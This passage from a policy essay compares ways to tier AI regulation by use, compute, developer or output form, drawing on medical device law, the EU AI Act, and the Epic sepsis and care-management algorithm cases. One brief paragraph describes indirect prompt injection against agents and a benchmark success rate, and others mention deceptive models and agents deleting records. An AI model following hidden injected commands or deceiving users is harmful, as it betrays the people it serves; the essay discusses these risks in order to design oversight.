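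In practice, the FDA does not review these products. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's purview and that it has loosened some limits on which digital tools qualify for its wellness exemption. In 2024, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter products that gives personalized wellness advice, and said this did not require a submission to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with many companies focusing on administrative work until the agency clarifies what it wants.

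The European position on general assistants is similar. Marsfeldt and colleagues write that systems such as ChatGPT typically fall outside device law because their makers do not intend them for medical purposes and warn users not to rely on them for health advice. They place health-focused chatbots in a gray zone because these chatbots invite medical questions. By their reasoning, a service that tailors its advice to uploaded records would be harder to keep outside device law than a general assistant, even if both used the same model.

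*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review, concludes that existing language models probably do not meet the requirements of device law. If regulators classed consumer chatbots as medical devices, the makers might therefore have to restrict health answers or withdraw them while they gathered evidence. This would protect some users from bad advice, but others would lose an explanation of a test result that they could not easily get elsewhere. If regulators leave the products alone, however, a company can avoid review by disclaiming the medical use that a more candid competitor declares.

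Other American authorities have started to act where the FDA has not. Steptoe's commentary lists several examples, most of them about mental health. Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025, and Rhode Island did the same in June 2026. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for practicing medicine without a license, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to provide information. About a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms are proceeding together in a San Francisco court.

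State laws may not last, because a December 2025 executive order authorized the Justice Department to challenge those the administration considers too burdensome. Lawsuits mostly come after someone has been hurt. Neither puts a consumer chatbot through the kind of review before sale that the FDA gave UpDoc's insulin calculator, even though OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

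## Domain, model scale and output form as bases for AI rules in general

Outside medicine, most AI products have no specialist agency to review them before sale, so lawmakers writing general AI rules have to decide what should determine the legal duties attached to a product. The European Union's AI Act combines several bases. In the United States, the debate has mostly been about which single basis to prefer: what people use a system for, how large its model is, or which company built it. Output form has a small role in the EU law and almost none in the American debate.

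### How the EU AI Act combines several bases

The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and labels some other systems "high-risk", according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Companies can sell high-risk systems, but they must manage their risks, document them and provide for human oversight.

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act by either of two routes. The product route covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside assessment. Medical device law is one of these laws, and it requires a notified body to assess software in Class IIa or above, so any such software that uses AI is high-risk. All six antibiotic tools would be high-risk by this route, whatever form their outputs take. If the proposed revision of Rule 11 moved some AI software down to Class I, that software would normally no longer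 be high-risk.

The use route depends on a list in the Act's Annex III, which includes scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets credit. The Act makes exceptions for listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, as Chakraborty and Setty (2026) explain in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*. One exception is for narrow procedural tasks, such as turning CVs into a standard format. This exception depends on how narrow the task is, not how narrow the output is, so a credit-scoring system is still high-risk even though it outputs a single number.

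The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including evaluating the model, reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules*. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), a threshold that the compliance guide agentliability-eu attributes to Article 51.

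Article 50 comes closest to a rule about output form. It requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system and to mark AI-generated content. Chakraborty and Setty point out that this is not really a tier, because a high-risk system can have these duties too. These duties also don't depend on how open-ended the outputs are. A bot that uses AI to choose among 20 prewritten replies generally has to disclose that it is a machine, just as a bot that writes freely does.

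| Part of the Act | What triggers it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | The practice itself | Eight since February 2, 2025; the ninth since December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Generality, with extra duties for systemic risk | Since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Transparency | Interacting with people or generating content | Since August 2, 2026; marking by generators already on the market since December 2, 2026 |
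| Listed high-risk uses | The intended use | From December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| AI in regulated products | The product and its need for outside assessment | From August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment also added the ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban depends on what an output shows, regardless of how many outputs are possible.

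One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus mostly postponed the rules and that its changes are "more cosmetic than real". The delay suggests that it is easier to decide which tier CV-ranking software belongs in than to specify what its maker must do.

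### What happens to a system with no declared use

A law based on intended use has a gap if developers can sell a general-purpose chatbot without declaring any intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of this gap. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system is high-risk. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

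This resembles how the IMDRF grid treats medical software with a broad intended use, where one critical use raises the category of the whole product. In both cases, open-ended systems tend to fall into a higher tier because their use is hard to limit. But a developer can still avoid the high-risk label without narrowing the chatbot's outputs by clearly and consistently excluding hiring, credit and the other listed uses.

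The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts. According to Mondaq, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under them, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Non-Device CDS exemption, by contrast, depends partly on a clinician's review. Under the guidelines, human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classed as high-risk.

### The case for regulating by use

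Wang and colleagues argue that rules should generally target what AI systems do and the consequences, not how developers build them. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, the harm is the same whether a simple formula or a language model made the mistake. One model can also cause unrelated harms in different uses, such as unsuitable material in a children's story and security holes in a company's code. A rule for the model cannot account for these differences, so Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be broad but shallow.

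They also warn that technical criteria become outdated, cover the wrong systems and encourage evasion. A compute threshold could miss a bot that uses little compute but spreads misinformation, yet include a harmless climate model. As an example of evasion, they cite EU rules on genetically modified crops. The rules targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the rules were meant to control.

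Wang and colleagues would accept technical criteria as a last resort, if three conditions hold. Rules about use must be impractical for the risk in question. The harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of a technical rule must outweigh its costs. They think catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, may justify technical criteria because waiting for the harm to appear could be disastrous.

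Output form describes what users receive, not how the system works inside, so it isn't quite the kind of criterion they criticize. But a tier based on it would have some of the same weaknesses. It would put a children's story generator in a higher tier than a credit score, and it would be hard to show that rules about use are impractical for either.

Stanovsky and colleagues also favor rules based on use, because they do not trust safety benchmarks to predict how a model will behave after release. They propose two tiers:

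- **High-risk applications**, such as medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and legal decision-making, would need a human in the loop and audits of the system's real outputs.
- **Lower-risk applications**, such as summarization, image generation and content recommendation, would need clear warnings or disclaimers, much as American law requires labels on hazardous household products.

This scheme has the advantage that an official could apply it without understanding the model. But the examples in its lower tier are tasks such as summarization, which can take place in any field, so a tool that summarizes patients' records for a diagnosis would fit both tiers. The scheme also relies heavily on human reviewers. Stanovsky and colleagues want research on interfaces that keep reviewers from approving outputs without scrutiny, and the experiments with doctors and radiologists suggest that this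 research is badly needed.

Several American laws and bills base their rules on how AI is used. Colorado passed a law in 2024 setting requirements for developers of "high-risk" systems across many fields. Wang and colleagues give two examples of how easily drafters confuse one type of AI with another. New York's bill A6453-B defined AI by its predictions, recommendations or decisions, but its provisions on the theft of model weights were clearly aimed at generative models. New Mexico's House Bill 60 included generated content in its definition, but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit score but very little sense for a chatbot.

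### The case for regulating large models or their developers

The main reason to regulate upstream is that a rule based on use comes too late if the danger arises during training or in the developer's own offices. A model that has learned to deceive people will have that tendency in every use, and most users cannot detect it.

Training compute is the usual upstream criterion. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's supporters meant the compute threshold as a rough way to identify the next generation of powerful models, not as the point at which models suddenly became dangerous.

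The EU's training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a rough proxy for danger. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the stored numbers in a model) times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations with 16 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.02 × 10²⁵ with 17 trillion, just over it. The extra trillion tokens probably make little difference to how dangerous the model is.

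Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that compute is also becoming a worse proxy. OpenAI's o1, released shortly after the veto, performed better partly because it used more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ line but still beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Training compute is also hard to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing used to make synthetic training data, or a failed training run that the developer restarted.

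Another option is to apply the rules once a model shows a dangerous ability, but then developers would have a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. The company would have duties covering all its risky activities, including some unrelated to the properties of a particular model. For example, it might fail to protect a secret algorithm from foreign spies, or connect many small models into a system more capable than any one of them.

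They compare AI companies to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. Medical device law also mostly approves products, and this works well for the apixaban rule. Version E of the antibiotic tool is more like the bank's product, because its advice could change whenever the developer of the underlying model releases an update.

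California has since combined the two approaches. Its 2025 law covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim their proposal is complete. It leaves out narrow tools, such as software that processes insurance claims. They also admit they have no very good answer for a future in which small companies can build dangerous models.

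### The case for regulating by output form

When a developer releases a general chatbot, nobody can say which field it belongs to, and a landlord may start using it to screen tenants a week later. In the EU, a company that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. Those duties make sense for a software firm with engineers, but a landlord has no way of testing a language model. A tier based on output form would apply to the developer, who is much better able to do the testing, from the day of release, before anyone had thought of screening tenants.

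Regulators could also apply such a tier without seeing the developer's training records or accounts, because they can look at the product and see whether it returns a number, a ranked list or free text. A small model whose output is as open-ended as a large one's would be in the same tier, so the tier would cover o1-mini and a company that spent only $50 million.

This is a good argument for some duties at release, but a less persuasive one for a whole system of tiers. A regulator can tell from the chatbot's range of outputs that it could discuss tenants, but not whether it would treat them fairly. The regulator would still have to name the uses to test, which would make the rule depend partly on use. The Commission's draft guidelines already give developers some responsibility for unplanned uses, because a developer who wants to avoid high-risk duties has to exclude the high-risk uses.

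People also find new uses for narrow outputs. Lenders were the original customers for credit scores, but American landlords now check applicants' scores too. Tiering by output form would put credit scores in a low tier at release and keep them there even after landlords began using them.

### Five tests for a basis

A good basis for tiers should track harm and be something officials can measure before release. It should also be hard to game, stay stable as products change and cover unforeseen uses. In the table, "evidence" means documented cases or measurements support the verdict, and "argument" means the verdict rests mainly on reasoning.

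| Test | Use or domain | Model scale | Developer | Output form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks harm | Fairly well (evidence) | Poorly for everyday harms (argument) | Plausibly for the most advanced systems (argument) | Poorly (some evidence, from medicine) |
| Measurable before release | Yes for single-purpose products, not for general ones (argument) | Mostly, with disputes over counting (argument) | Yes (argument) | The kind of output, but not the degree of openness (argument) |
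| Hard to game | No (evidence, from medicine) | No (argument) | Probably (argument) | No (argument) |
| Stable as products change | Fairly (argument) | No (evidence) | Fairly (argument) | Only if products keep the same interface (argument) |
| Covers unforeseen uses | Partly (evidence) | Yes, above the threshold (argument) | Yes, for large companies (argument) | Yes, but only for open-ended products (argument) |

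Most of these verdicts rest on argument, since no country has run two of these systems side by side and compared the results.

A system's use tracks harm better than its model scale or output form does, partly because investigators have documented harm in the fields that lawmakers tend to list. Stanovsky and colleagues cite biased risk scores in criminal justice and racial disparities in health care algorithms. But a broad definition of use can cover many harmless activities. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied to AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. Two critics of the bill, Ball and Ramakrishnan, argue that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected that reading.

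The evidence that output form is a poor basis for AI rules comes from the medical experiments, in which both single-category outputs and written advice misled clinicians. These experiments are limited evidence about other fields.

Makers can get around rules based on use. Many health chatbots, for example, present themselves as medical experts without device approval. A company could get around a compute threshold by stopping training slightly early. It could get around a tier based on output form by putting a menu in front of a chatbot or removing the explanations from its answers.

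A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting into several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Their argument is convincing for the largest companies, though no one has tested it on AI developers.

A list of uses should go out of date slowly, because people will still be applying for jobs and loans in ten years. The European Commission must still review the EU's list every year and can add to it. Output form can change quickly, because a maker can add a chat window to an old product in one update. Dexcom did something similar with its glucose sensors.

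Schuett and colleagues observe that specific rules are easier to enforce but date quickly, while broad principles adapt better but give companies less certainty. "More than 10²⁵ operations" is a specific rule, while "more open-ended systems need more oversight" is closer to a principle and would probably date more slowly. But a regulator could not use that principle to assign products to tiers until someone had defined the boundaries between tiers, and those boundaries would date like any other specific rule.

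**Unforeseen uses.** The AI Act is evidence that a list of uses does not cover everything, since lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to a proposal that was mostly about uses. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining protection should come from outside AI law. Making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory equipment as well as information, so governments can screen orders for dangerous materials whether or not the buyer used a chatbot. Screening would work even if no tier covered the AI system, but it doesn't help with harms that need no physical materials, such as an unfair loan refusal.

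### Six systems under three kinds of tier

The table shows the differences for actual products. It uses the EU's list for the domain column and the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for the compute column. It assumes that the credit score, CV ranker and translation tool run on small models trained for those tasks, and that the other three products run on a model above the threshold.

| System | By domain | By compute | By output form |
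|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | High | Low | Low |
| CV ranker | High | Low | Low |
| Translation tool | Low | Low | Middle |
| Legal drafting assistant | Low if sold to law firms | High | High |
| General chatbot | High, unless its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses | High | High |
| Coding agent | Usually low | High | High |

The compute column describes the model, and the AI Act places the extra duties for systemic risk on the model's developer. A small firm that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model would not normally have those duties.

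*The credit score and the CV ranker* are the clearest problem for rules based on either compute or output form. Training a simple credit model with 50 variables on 100 passes through the records of a million borrowers takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations by the same estimate. The EU's threshold is more than 300 trillion times higher, yet the score can decide whether a family gets a mortgage. The CV ranker can put 100 CVs in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, or 525 bits, so it looks more open-ended when outputs are counted. But every output is an ordering of the same list, and an employer may look only at the top five. If regulators used only output form, these two tools would get the least scrutiny, although narrow systems like them have caused well-documented harm.

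A translation tool can produce almost any text, but it belongs in the middle tier because each translation has to mean the same as the original, and a bilingual reader can check that. Tiering by open-endedness would put all its uses in that tier, even though their risks differ widely. A tourist who mistranslates a menu loses very little, while a hospital that mistranslates a consent form might operate on someone who did not agree to it. Only a rule based on use can separate these cases.

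*The legal drafting assistant* is harder to judge. The EU's list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer draft a contract. Language models invent facts and sources, and Wang and colleagues add that a lawyer who uses one may expose clients' confidential information. Tiering by output form would cover a real risk that the list leaves out. However, a lawyer has a professional duty to check the draft and can lose their license for neglecting it. If the company sold the same assistant to people without lawyers, no lawyer would check its drafts, but its outputs would be just as open-ended. Tiering by who uses the product would capture that difference better.

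*The coding agent* best shows why rules should look beyond domain. Writing software is not on the EU's list, even though an agent with access to a company's systems could delete its customer records or introduce a security flaw into a product that millions of people use. Compute and output form both put the agent in a high tier, but most of the danger comes from what it has permission to do. If it could only suggest code for an engineer to review, it could write the same programs and would be much less likely to delete anything. Autonomy explains this difference better than open-endedness does, as it did for version F of the antibiotic tool.

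All three methods put a general chatbot in a high tier, but they would impose different duties on its developer. A rule based on use would require the developer to examine hiring and credit decisions. A compute rule is aimed more at severe risks, such as help with weapons. A rule based on output form would presumably require tests of free text, though its supporters would still have to specify which tests.

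### What medicine has that other fields lack

Medical regulators can offer a tier as lenient as the Non-Device CDS exemption partly because of the institutions around the software. Three of these institutions matter most for anyone copying the device rules elsewhere.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, who have years of training and can lose their licenses. Lawyers are also trained and licensed, so a rule based on independent review might suit a legal drafting assistant. But a manager with no special training can buy a CV ranker, and lawmakers would have less reason to assume that the manager can recognize a bad ranking. The Commission's decision to disregard human involvement when it classifies systems seems sensible in a law that covers both licensed and unlicensed users.

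**Agreed standards of care.** Doctors disagree about many cases, but clinical guidelines give evaluators a starting point, and a biopsy or later laboratory test can often show who was right. Employers have no such guideline for choosing the best candidate. Lenders can see who repays, but only among the applicants they approved. Suppose a bank uses a score to approve 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. The bank knows its default rate is 5%, but it never learns how many of the other 300 would have repaid. An evaluator could not calculate the score's sensitivity and specificity from these records, even though its output is as narrow as version A's.

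Device makers' fault reports can help the FDA notice problems that testing missed, but makers of Non-Device CDS do not have to file them. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report incidents, and makers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale once those rules apply. But reporting depends on someone noticing the harm. A hospital notices when a patient has a severe bleed and can investigate the dose, whereas a rejected job applicant usually sees only the rejection and may not know that software ranked the application.

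## Where ranking by open-endedness goes wrong, and how it might be repaired

Open-ended products are harder to test, so a regulator who rejects open-endedness as the only basis for a rule might still make it part of one. The regulator would then need to know where ranking by open-endedness alone would go wrong, and which of those errors a better rule could correct.

### Narrow outputs that failed patients

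Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic Systems' electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes it gave each patient a risk score, and it alerted staff if the score passed a chosen value. An alert is a yes-or-no output, as narrow as the output of version A of the antibiotic tool, so a ranking by open-endedness would have put the model in the lowest tier.

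Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 past hospitalizations at their health system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

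The model's AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But the model would then miss more cases.

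The Michigan study measured accuracy, not deaths, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without an alert. But the stakes were high. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At settings that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

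American health systems and insurers used a commercial algorithm's risk score, another narrow output, to help choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

They compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward for the program anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically put forward, instead of 17.7%.

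The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict health care costs as a stand-in for need, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile, but only 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the sickest among them had been picked.

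The maker confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker to have the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. New York regulators told the maker's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. UnitedHealth answered that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do".

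In 2024 the US health department, HHS, issued a rule against discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rule requires those who run these programs to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use in patient care, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. This duty depends on how people use a tool, not on the form of its output. A court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025. The Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among those parts, and HHS says it will keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination.

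UnitedHealth was right that the model predicted cost well, and Epic had used data from 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate its model. In both cases the developers could easily score the output, but they scored it against a poor benchmark. A narrow output makes testing simpler, but it doesn't ensure that developers test for the right thing.

#### Recalls of AI devices

Recall records add many smaller cases. The FDA had authorized no generative AI devices by late 2024, so recalls up to then involved older kinds of AI, most of which give fixed kinds of output. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with recall records and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, counting each device in a recall as a separate event. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109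 of the events. About 43% of all the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. Adjusting for other features shrank the gap. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, in which devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall.

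These figures show that narrow devices fail often enough to need evidence before sale. There were no open-ended devices to compare them with, so the figures cannot show whether those would fail more often.

#### Letting consequence set the minimum

The simplest correction is to set a minimum tier based on how much harm an error could cause, however narrow the system's output. A sepsis alert would then start in a high tier because a missed case can be fatal.

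The care-management score is a harder case. A regulator would have to count the help that people fail to get and how many people a single error affects. By industry estimates, health organizations apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. A regulator who considered only the worst immediate injury to one patient might rank the score low, because missing a place in a program rarely kills anyone within hours.

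A high tier would not have been enough by itself. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies. If Epic had tested the model against a good benchmark but at only one hospital, it might still have picked a hospital where the model worked.

### Open outputs that do little harm

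When a novelist asks a chatbot for ways to end a chapter, the output is about as open-ended as any product's can be, but the novelist ignores the ideas if they are bad. By the earlier counting method, a 1,000-token reply can carry about 16,600 bits, while a sepsis alert carries 1.

The evidence here is mostly expert judgment, because nobody records harm that did not happen. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) sort AI agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. They put health care in the top tier, content generation in the second lowest, and drafting with human review in the lowest. They have not tested these placements against data on actual failures.

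Fiction can still cause harm, however. Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI concerns chatbots that allegedly posed as psychiatrists, and a company could describe those chatbots as characters in a story. A regulator therefore can't exempt all "fiction" or "entertainment". Oversight should depend on whether people are likely to rely on the output for something important, as a lonely teenager might and a novelist probably wouldn't.

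One way to keep harmless products out of the higher tiers is to count open-endedness only when a product's failures could do more than a set amount of harm. A poetry generator and a crossword helper would then both stay in the lowest tier, while a free-text treatment plan could face more scrutiny than a yes/no answer about the same patients. Open-endedness mostly makes a regulator less certain about how often a product fails, and whether that rate is 1% or 30% hardly matters if the worst failure is a dull poem.

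Someone still has to set that level. A regulator might place it at the point where a wrong output could foreseeably lead to an injury that needs treatment, or to the loss of a job or a home. A chatbot sold for brainstorming would normally fall below that level, but one sold as a companion for people with depression would reach it even if most of its conversations were trivial.

### When the output is an action

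Suppose an AI agent on a hospital ward can issue ten commands, each of which takes effect immediately. Seven only read records or write private notes. The other three place an order, cancel an order and delete a record. At each step the agent has ten possible outputs, fewer than version B of the antibiotic tool, which chooses among 40 drugs. But over 20 steps it can follow any of 10²⁰ sequences of commands.

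Neither number is a good measure of the danger. The agent's 20 steps come to about 66 bits, compared with about 3,300 for the free-text treatment plan, so the agent looks far less open-ended than a page of advice. Without the three commands that change something, the agent could no longer alter anyone's care, but it would still have 7²⁰ possible sequences, or about 80 quadrillion. An agent with only two commands, "wait" and "delete this record", has as few outputs per step as a yes/no alert, but deleting a record can do lasting damage.

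A better measure would be based on which effects the agent can cause and whether anyone can undo them. On the ward, a nurse can ignore a bad note and a pharmacist can cancel a wrong order before anyone gives the drug, but nobody can take back a dose the patient has swallowed. Effects also depend on how commands combine. Reading a record and sending a message are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can send the record to the wrong person.

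Some proposals for grading oversight of agents already consider reversibility. Syed and colleagues reserve their top tier for irreversible harm and put significant but recoverable harm one tier lower. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) suggests sorting the tasks of coding agents at banks and other regulated firms by four features: how they affect regulated functions, how close they are to customers, whether the firm can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data are. A person would have to approve a change to a credit approval rule before the agent wrote it, but the agent could add a field to an internal log without asking.

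Kang's procedure gives reversibility less weight than this suggests. Reversibility changes the result only for code that indirectly affects customers, so a task that permanently deleted purely internal records could end up in the tier with the least oversight.

The number of steps still matters, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 steps. An agent could do better than this if it checks its own work, or worse if it builds on its mistakes.

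Agents can also take instructions from the wrong people. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides a command in a web page or email that the agent will read. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. Newer models may resist better, but the risk comes from what the agent reads and what it has permission to do, and counting its possible outputs doesn't measure either.

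Listing the effects an agent can have is practical if it has ten fixed commands. It is much harder if one of the commands is "run this code", because the code can do anything the computer's permissions allow. A regulator would have to examine those permissions instead, including which accounts the agent can use, how much money it can spend and which records it can change.

### Gaming and drift

The maker of version E, the open conversation, could respond to strict duties for free text by limiting the same model to answering "yes" or "no". The product would then be easier to test because it would have only two possible outputs, but the model could still misread a patient's record or follow a mistaken hint in it.

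If doctors can still type any question they like, they could also recover much of what the maker removed, getting a complete prescription one answer at a time from a tool that officially has two outputs. The tightly constrained version of the treatment plan had 1,600 possible regimens. Each yes/no answer can rule out half of the remaining options, so 11 well-chosen questions are enough to single out one regimen.

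A maker could also assemble an open-ended system from narrow parts, and a regulator who examined each part separately would see only simple tools. For example, four modules might separately choose the drug, dose, route and duration. None has more than 40 outputs, but together they can produce all 1,600 regimens. If the doctor can run them again to add a second drug, they can also produce about 1.2 million two-drug plans.

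Assessing the *deployed configuration* would deal with both problems. That is the product as its users receive it, including the questions it accepts, its settings and how its parts work together. The sepsis model shows how much settings can matter. Wong and colleagues found that it caught 60% of cases at an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, but at a threshold of 37 at Emory Healthcare. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients, even though the software and the form of its output would have been the same.

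Products also change after a regulator has assessed them. An update can widen a product's scope, as when Dexcom added generated advice to its glucose sensors. It can also change how well a product works without changing the type of output. Epic's second sepsis model still gave a score from 0 to 100, but it used a different statistical method and each hospital could tune it to its own patients. That update was an improvement, but a rule that required reassessment only when outputs became more open-ended would not have applied to it, or to a similar update that made the model worse.

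Kang would move a task to a higher tier immediately if its scope expanded, monitoring found an anomaly, the regulations changed or there was a security incident. Moving it down would require at least 20 consecutive clean deployments and other conditions, such as approval by compliance staff. By the same calculation that gave an upper bound of 1% for 300 clean cases, 20 clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. That standard may be acceptable for an internal logging tool, but it would be far too weak for a product that treats patients.

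The abrupt category lines that worried the Chamber of Commerce also give makers an incentive to game the rules. Regulators can reduce that incentive by scaling duties gradually. For example, they could ask for 30 test cases with no failures if a 10% failure rate would be tolerable, 300 if the limit were 1%, and 3,000 if it were 0.1%, with intermediate numbers for limits in between. They could also scale the share of outputs that experts review after sale, but not the permission to sell itself.

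### A repaired rule

The rule below combines these corrections. It is a construction from the preceding arguments, and no regulator has adopted it.

1. Assess the finished product in its deployed configuration, for the uses that its maker intends or can foresee.
2. Set the minimum tier by the worst realistic consequence of an error: tier 1 if it is limited, tier 2 if serious and tier 3 if severe. Take into account lost help, the number of people affected and whether anyone can undo the effect.
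3. Add one tier if the product directs its user to a particular action, or two if it acts without a person's approval.
4. From tier 2 upward, use open-endedness to decide what kind of testing the maker must do and how much monitoring must follow.
5. Repeat the assessment when the model, uses, permissions or range of outputs changes.

Consequence and directiveness together would set the tier, much as they do on the FDA's two axes, and openness would affect only what makers have to do within it. Tier 5 would carry the strictest duties. Tier 1 would carry no special duties, so the novelist's chatbot, which belongs there, would have none however freely it wrote.

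The table applies the rule to the six antibiotic tools for patients who may have sepsis. It also shows the tier for six tools of the same design that choose among harmless creams for athlete's foot. The second column ranks the tools by number of possible outputs, most open-ended first, as a rule based on openness alone would.

| Version | Rank by openness alone | Tier for sepsis | Tier for athlete's foot | Testing and monitoring that suit its outputs |
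|---|---|---|---|---|
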